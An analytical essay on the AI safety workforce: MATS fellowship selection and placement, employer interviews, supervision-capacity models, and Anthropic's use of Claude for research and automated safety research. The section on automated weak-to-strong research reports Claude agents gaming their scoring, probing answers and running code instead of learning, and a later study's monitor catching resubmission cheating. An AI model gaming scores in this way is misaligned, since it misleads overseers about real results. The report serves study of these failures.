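For the summer 2026 cohort, applicants described their background and chose one or more research tracks, which took most of them one to two hours. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest on their research, technical and social skills. Mentors then chose from those who remained. The table uses figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

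| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Took a mentor's test or interview, or received an invitation to one | 519 | 24% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Each fellow and their mentor agree on a project in the first few weeks, and the fellow works on it full-time for ten to twelve weeks. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and some spend much more. A research manager on MATS's staff also checks in regularly, comments on plans and helps when a project stalls. At the end, fellows present their results to people from the field. MATS gave each summer fellow $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing and meals (MATS, 2026).

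About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months. MATS accepts roughly 80 per cent of those who apply for this extension, according to its *Summer 2026*. For the autumn 2026 cohort, it arranges monthly funding of $7,680 for living costs and $8,000 for computing, so six extra months cost about $94,000 per fellow.

A fellowship trains researchers and also gives prospective employers evidence of their ability. By the end of a long extension, a senior researcher has watched the fellow work for about 15 months. Employers told MATS that they trust this kind of first-hand knowledge, or the word of a colleague who has it, more than qualifications, interviews or publications. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

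### How many fellows stay in the field

The research fellowships expect to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. These rates overstate how hard it is to get into a fellowship, because people apply to several. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of ten programmes has a 26 per cent chance of a place in at least one. People also reapply. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26 per cent, had applied before.

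The number of fellows also overstates how many people are looking for work. Kairos, a non-profit that trains newcomers, runs the largest research programme, SPAR, which people can join remotely and part-time. Some of its fellows are presumably students who won't want a full-time job for years. Other people do two fellowships and may be counted twice.

MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded a start-up in the field. Its newer figure for direct work is 75 per cent of everyone who graduated before 2026. If 300 of its roughly 500 alumni finished before 2025 (a split assumed here for illustration), the two figures imply about 68 per cent for the 2025 graduates. The lower rate could mean jobs have become harder to find, but recent graduates have also had less time to look.

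Other programmes may do worse, because MATS can choose unusually strong candidates. Christopher Clay tried to check this in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine late-stage fellowships. He also arrived at about 80 per cent, but calls the result directional. He had no formal definition of safety work and judged the profiles by eye. A third of the profiles come from MATS, and some belong to people who were still fellows. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. Another 11 per cent did a further fellowship afterwards, so some of those "working in safety" may not have had a job yet.

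Some alumni go on to make AI more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. MATS found three early alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

A placement rate doesn't measure what a fellowship adds. MATS admits people who already have strong skills and an interest in safety, and some of them would have found safety jobs without it.

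### What employers told MATS and BlueDot

John Teichman of MATS carried out all 23 interviews in late 2025, with people at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Their main complaint was that too few senior researchers can supervise juniors. An organisation short of supervisors can be unable to take on more staff even when it has the money. It becomes very cautious about hiring and prefers people who need no guidance, because a bad hire takes up time that its senior staff don't have.

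Teichman also found that some of the larger organisations clearly had the capacity to grow. Internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring, so more supervisors would not have helped.

He also asked about demand for three types of researcher, which MATS Research had defined after 31 earlier interviews in 2024.

| Type | What they do | Where they come from | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Develops new research directions by linking theory and experiment | Years of reading and debate within the field | Low in 2024, but most technical organisations expect it to rise by late 2027 |
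| Iterator | Designs and runs experiments quickly, usually within an existing research programme | Engineering or science, often with six months or more of extra training | Strong in 2024 and 2025 |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to help researchers | Management jobs elsewhere, plus time to learn about AI safety | Strong in 2024 at organisations with 10 to 30 staff, and growing in 2025 |

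Small organisations had little use for Connectors because most had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it. Employers expect this to change as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so it is unclear how reliable such expectations are.

The interviews show what employers believe, but not how large the shortage is. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, and fewer interviews covered policy work. Teichman published a summary of impressions, without counts of vacancies, qualified applicants or juniors per supervisor. Managers may also find it easier to blame a lack of senior researchers than their organisation's pay or hiring process. MATS depends on donations, so it benefits if donors believe the field needs training programmes. However, it mostly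 trains juniors, so it had little reason to invent the finding that employers can't absorb more of them.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, found the same demand for independent people when it interviewed employers, but it emphasises pay more than supervision. Those employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with a strong record in another field who care enough about AI risk to accept less. Higher pay would presumably ease part of their shortage. BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course, which could give a good engineer some background but not prepare a beginner to lead research.

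The agreement between the two sets of interviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because the field is small and some employers may have spoken to both organisations.

### A model of supervision capacity

Suppose the field has 200 senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors (both figures are invented). If every place is free at the start of the year, they can take 400 juniors, or 18 per cent of 2,250 fellows, the middle of the expected range. If juniors need guidance for longer than a year, many places are still occupied when the next fellows arrive. On average, *Sk*/*T* places open each year, where *S* is the number of supervisors, *k* the number of juniors each can take, and *T* the number of years a junior needs guidance.

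| Juniors per supervisor | One year of guidance | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 places (9% of fellows) | 100 (4%) | 50 (2%) |
| 2 | 400 (18%) | 200 (9%) | 100 (4%) |
| 4 | 800 (36%) | 400 (18%) | 200 (9%) |

Juniors who become supervisors create new places. If all juniors start together, a share *p* of them become supervisors after *T* years, and nobody leaves, the number of supervisors is multiplied by 1 + *kp* every *T* years. The next table starts with 200 supervisors who take two juniors each.

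| Years a junior needs to become a supervisor | Share who become one | Supervisors after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half | 3,200 |
| 2 | A quarter | about 1,000 |
| 4 | Half | 800 |
| 4 | A quarter | 450 |
| 8 | Half | 400 |

If half the juniors become supervisors after two years, the field can take 2,250 new fellows a year after eight years. If they need four years, reaching that intake takes twenty years. With four-year training, giving each supervisor four juniors instead of two creates more places immediately, but it leads to only 1,800 supervisors after eight years, compared with 3,200 if the field halves the training time instead. Juniors who get less attention probably also learn more slowly, so larger groups may conflict with faster training.

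MATS's 80 per cent placement figure is compatible with the model, in which at most 18 per cent of all fellows find places if each supervisor takes two juniors. Eighty per cent of MATS's 500 alumni is 400 people over about four years, or 100 a year, which is few enough to fit the model easily. MATS could therefore place most of its fellows while most of those from other programmes found no safety work. If 80 per cent of all 2,250 fellows found safety work, the field would have to absorb 1,800 people in one year, far more than the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in total. Even a field twice that size could hardly hire so many.

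If senior researchers have so little time, it is surprising that so many offered to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS planned for 80 fellows but received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted 223. Another 115 people applied to mentor the following summer.

Quality is part of the explanation. MATS asked 12 advisers from the field to rate the volunteer mentors and mostly took those who scored at least 7 out of 10. Mentoring a fellow takes much less time than supervising an employee, sometimes as little as an hour a week for three months. The 38 mentors MATS chose had two fellows each on average. At that rate, 200 mentors could guide 1,600 fellows a year in four rounds, but could supervise only 400 junior employees year-round. The field can therefore train far more fellows than it can employ, and the lack of supervisors matters most when fellows look for their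 first job.

### Managers, operators and grantmakers

Research managers can free up senior researchers' time by planning projects with juniors, following their progress and dealing with problems that don't need an expert. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this help let each of the 200 seniors take three juniors instead of two, and that one manager could support ten juniors. Sixty managers could then support all 600 juniors, adding 200 places, whereas 60 more senior researchers would add only 120. Zurek found that research managers are among the hardest people to hire, even though they don't have to be great researchers.

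A lack of senior operations staff can also hold up research hiring. If a growing organisation can't find a head of operations, it may have to postpone hiring several researchers. Employers say they have to choose between junior candidates who know the field and experienced managers who are new to it.

People disagree about how much knowledge of AI safety these jobs require. MATS Research reported in 2024 that organisations often hired Amplifiers with little background in the field. Some operations professionals think a good programme manager can learn enough in two or three weeks. People who run training programmes reply that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers often get these wrong for months. Both could be right about different jobs, since a manager at a large organisation has colleagues to ask. But an employer that demands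 deep knowledge of AI safety for every post will find few candidates.

Most people with security skills work in other industries. Zurek found very few programmes that prepare them for AI safety work, despite strong demand from AI companies. She also warns that AI systems' growing ability to find security flaws makes future demand hard to predict.

Policy organisations can draw on more training programmes. Zurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance and guessed that several hundred people a year complete them. At least a few of these programmes admitted fewer people than they had room for, despite many applications. A fellowship at a think tank can't fully replace the government experience that employers want.

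There are only 30 to 60 grantmakers, but their number is rising. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from four to ten grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Funders often hire young people as grantmakers, partly because experienced safety researchers who leave research for grantmaking are hard to replace. Zurek expected an Anthropic IPO to bring in more money than the existing grantmakers could handle. The shortage of grantmakers will matter more if the company's employees and early investors give generously.

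Training still favours researchers. About seven fellowships prepare people for other work, including journalism, policy, communications and founding organisations, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026. Very few of these fellows go on to run programmes or operations at safety organisations. In response, Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation started the Generator Residency, in which 15 to 30 people spend three months running projects such as conferences or recruitment drives. MATS has added tracks for security and for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers is the easiest way to strengthen the field.

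Most of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from a small group of people. Zurek had been in the field for four months when she wrote her review, and she warns that it relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. She found no solid data on whether the field lacks founders or leaders.

### Rejected applicants and personal connections

Many applicants find talk of a shortage hard to believe. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. In interviews about trying to enter the field, experienced professionals described slow and confusing hiring processes. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several gave up because they couldn't tell what employers wanted. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI safety.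 MATS's interviewees, however, named government experience as the main thing policy candidates lack.

Employers also complain that some applicants use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advert that they can't discuss the experience listed, and that some with impressive careers do badly in practical tests. But one hiring manager said that every round brings in at least 20 people who seem qualified from the start, which is more than that employer has posts for.

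Applying also takes a lot of time. MATS's 2,203 summer applicants each spent one to two hours on the first stage alone, for a total of about 2,200 to 4,400 hours, or 17 to 35 hours for every place offered.

Critics object most to the reliance on personal connections. Employers defend it as the best information they can get when a poor choice would waste scarce supervision time. MATS's own data partly support the critics. In its review of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that references from people at safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference. But these references were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings of fellows, and most of that link disappeared once the analysis included other information about the applicant. Connections therefore seem to help applicants get in more than they help MATS find good researchers, though the samples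 are small.

Other selection methods have the same weakness. Scores on a standard coding test predicted whom MATS admitted but not how mentors rated them. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything in the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures cover only people who got in, whose applications were all fairly strong, so the same information would probably predict more across all applicants. Applications can be used to rule out weak candidates, but ranking the best ones is largely guesswork. Some of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would therefore probably have done as well as some of the 126 who received offers.

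With little effort, programmes could lose fewer qualified applicants. Zurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard and were rejected only for lack of room, and passing their names to similar programmes, which could let them skip the first round. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by subject and required experience so that programmes can refer applicants to suitable ones.

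### Work trials, mentor reports and senior recruits

Some of MATS's interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship does. Employers can see how someone works in their own organisation during a trial, and people without connections could get a chance to prove themselves. But other interviewees said that even three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close guidance. If so, four weeks won't be enough to identify the independence that employers say they need most. Trials also take up supervisors' time, and many people with a job or a family can't leave for a month. In the model, trials could improve selection for the 400 places but would not increase their number.

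Standard mentor reports would be cheaper. At the end of a fellowship, the mentor would rate qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence on a common scale, and the fellow could show the ratings to employers who have never met the mentor. MATS already collects similar ratings for its own use, but they contain less detail than they seem to. Mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all of them, so a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. Employers might learn more from specific questions, such as how often the fellow needed help choosing the next experiment, or how the fellow ranks among everyone the mentor has supervised.

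Recruiting experienced people from outside the field is the only one of these proposals that adds supervisors directly. Suppose 100 experienced researchers from universities and industry each needed six months of guidance, and half of them could then supervise two juniors each. They would fill the equivalent of 50 of the 400 places for a year, then create 100 new ones. Training 100 juniors for four years would take eight times as much supervision to get the same result. The experienced recruits would cost more, and some would find that their judgement doesn't carry over to a field with few settled methods. Employers would also have to get better at assessing careers unlike their own, which many still do poorly, experienced applicants' accounts suggest.

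## Anthropic's use of AI for research: does it ease the shortage of people?

Safety organisations that lack researchers could also give some of the work to AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how much it already does this and has tested whether Claude can do safety research.

### How much of the work Claude does

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share above 80 per cent in May, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding tool in February 2025. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to build and review the result.

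In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing puts the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter. Research output can't have grown nearly that much. Anthropic thinks even the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

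In September 2026, the company published a broader estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It found that Claude led about 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
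2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and what part AI plays.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude didn't reach full autonomy in any category, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work.

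The estimate depends on Claude's ratings of its own work, which could be too generous. Tasks that make up most of the work can also contribute little of the value. For example, choosing a research question may take an afternoon, but it determines whether the next month of experiments is useful.

### Has research become faster?

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined whether using AI for research makes Anthropic's models improve faster. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which means that AI alone would have raised the pace by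 about 80 per cent.

The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. METR did rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, because AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

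Employees' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2026 survey on AI use, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap presumably arises because people who can work faster also take on less important tasks.

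Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong results of one new model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. The accounts could both be accurate if the effect only became noticeable in the autumn. The October report still shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to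 how many researchers a company could do without.

### Claude as a safety researcher

Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research are more relevant to the safety workforce. In April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the weaker model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a model eight times its size had to learn from those unreliable judgements. The larger model scored 0 if it did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct judgements.

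Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they had more working hours than the two people and could submit their answers for scoring as often as they liked.

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, while the other failed on programming. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents tend to produce ideas that rely on peculiarities of the data and models they are given.

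The agents also cheated. Some found the right answer to a question by submitting both possible answers in turn and checking which one raised the score. In the programming test, they ran the programs to see which worked instead of learning from the weaker model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment that followed in August. Teams of five Claude agents were given ten known faults of AI models to correct, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks and then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods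 closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per fault. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent, according to Anthropic, but the best human idea came much closer to the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which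 people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

The checks were stricter than in April. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements mostly held up. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

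The agents were also cheap. A researcher cost $150 an hour, so one human idea could cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, plus rental of the processors that trained the models. For a similar sum, an employer can get one untested idea from an experienced researcher or about 150 tested ideas from Claude.

Starting the agents off with a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. A lack of ideas may therefore no longer limit progress on problems with a good benchmark. But many of the hardest safety problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, have no such benchmark. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research on these problems can be dangerous because people may not notice its errors.

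Both experiments come from Anthropic, which would benefit if governments and customers believed that its models could make AI safe. It has published the code for both, so others can check the results on small models.

### One person, five projects

Whether results like these reduce the need for people depends on how much human work remains. Suppose a safety project takes a researcher 1,000 hours, and AI can do 800 hours of that work without taking up any human time. The researcher then spends 200 hours per project and can do five in the time one used to take. But someone has to check the AI's work, and the gain shrinks quickly as checking takes longer.

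| Hours of checking per project | Human hours per project | Projects per 1,000 human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5 |
| 200 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 500 | 2 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.8 |

In general, AI multiplies output per person by 1/(1 − *a* + *c*), where *a* is the share of the original hours of work that AI does and *c* is the checking time as a share of the original hours. If all safety research were like this, the 604 full-time equivalents in McAleese's count could do the work of 3,020 if no checking were needed, but only 1,208 if each project needed 300 hours of checking.

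AI is a substitute for researchers if it leads employers to want fewer of them, and a complement if it leads them to want more. A non-profit with only 20 such projects to do needs 20,000 hours of work without AI and 4,000 with it, so it can manage with a fifth of the staff. If it instead has hundreds of ideas worth testing, and donors who will pay for the tests, it has more reason to hire, because each researcher completes five projects instead of one. Wen and colleagues say safety research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that AI will mostly be a complement to people who can run projects well.

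Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much other work limits the gain. A comment on Kwa's note points out that if coding took half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The increase was much larger, so either other work is less of a limit than that or much of the new code adds little. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and concludes that researchers' output has more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree.

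People already spend much of their remaining time checking AI's work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also uses AI to check AI. One of its monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. If we assume for illustration that each review takes half an hour, the 50 take 25 hours a week. Reviewing all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full-time, more than McAleese counted in the entire field.

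For now, checking research ideas is easier than checking everything agents do. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect this to change if agents come up with ideas that people can't easily follow.

### Fewer junior posts, and fewer future supervisors

AI mostly saves the time of junior staff. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accept the AI's code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose research directions, judge results and direct AI systems. Teichman told a reader that AI companies still want Iterators, who run the experiments,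 but admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years.

Using AI for research might not ease the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a senior researcher spends 150 hours on a 1,000-hour project, 50 choosing the question and 100 guiding the junior researcher who does the rest. If AI takes over most of the junior's work and the senior spends 100 hours checking it, the organisation saves the junior's salary, but the senior can't run any more projects than before. If checking takes only 25 hours, the senior can run twice as many.

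Employers who stop hiring juniors will have fewer people to promote to senior roles. In the earlier model of supervision, 200 supervisors with two juniors each grow to 800 in eight years if half the juniors become supervisors after four years. With one junior each, they grow to only 450. AI could offset this by helping people learn faster, since a junior who runs five projects a year sees more ideas fail than one who spends the year on a single project. If that halved the training time, 200 supervisors with one junior each would grow to about 1,000 in the same eight years. But juniors who accept AI's work without question may run many projects and learn little from them.

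No single employer has much reason to solve this problem, because a competitor can hire the new senior after the employer has paid for four years of training. Donors and governments could fund junior posts as training, even where AI could do the work more cheaply. Fellowships could also give newcomers more practice in finding errors in AI-written code and results, and less in running routine experiments. Newcomers can still contribute to research. Chen, for example, worked on the August experiment as an Anthropic fellow.

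### Could a small safety workforce be enough?

Optimists can point out that automated research suits a small field particularly well, because an organisation can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, without recruitment, visas or months of guidance. In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training closed 72 per cent. The test measured only the same ten faults, so it doesn't show that Claude could replace that training. But if each generation of AI could do most of the work of making the next one safe, a few hundred people who set the goals and check the results might be enough.

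AI's judgement is also improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. In April 2026, another copy of Claude preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Because the test covered only researchers' mistakes, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. If the trend continues, though, good judgement may soon stop being scarce.

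Pessimists reply that AI also speeds up the development of more capable models, perhaps more than it speeds up safety research. Companies can train AI on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as coding and mathematics. This works less well where success is hard to define, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's tests. The models METR tested also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may only appear when an agent works for days, so each experiment takes much longer than the half-hour of training in their study.

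The important measure is how much safety work gets done before AI reaches a given level of capability. If AI makes capabilities advance twice as fast but safety researchers only 1.5 times as productive, they will have done 25 per cent less by that point than they would have without AI. If it makes them 2.5 times as productive, they will have done 25 per cent more. (The doubling is METR's estimate for Anthropic; the figures for safety research are invented.) A faster pace also leaves less time to train people, because a junior researcher still needs years to become a supervisor. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

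The pessimists have the stronger case for the near future, because current AI is not good at the work that safety organisations find hardest to staff. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to replace having and testing ideas as the main constraint on safety research. METR already struggles to find people who can design them well, and current models can't. AI will probably reduce the need for people who run experiments and make people who can design tests and judge the results even more valuable.

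### What researchers outside the companies can use

Independent researchers can afford some automated research. Wen and colleagues spent $18,000, less than two months' pay for a researcher earning $150,000 a year. Both experiments used mainly small models that anyone can download. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models.

But outsiders can't repeat the tests that matter most. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no clear benefit. A university group without access to Anthropic's production systems could not have run this test, and might have published the method as a success. Likewise, only Anthropic could have let Claude train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8.

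Early access to new models is also rare outside the companies. For a report on the risks of AI, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, access that its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "unprecedented". Few other non-profits can expect the same. If the best internal model could save 80 per cent of the hours a project takes and the best public one only 60 per cent (invented figures), a researcher inside a company could run five projects in the time an outsider needs for two and a half, ignoring time spent on checking.
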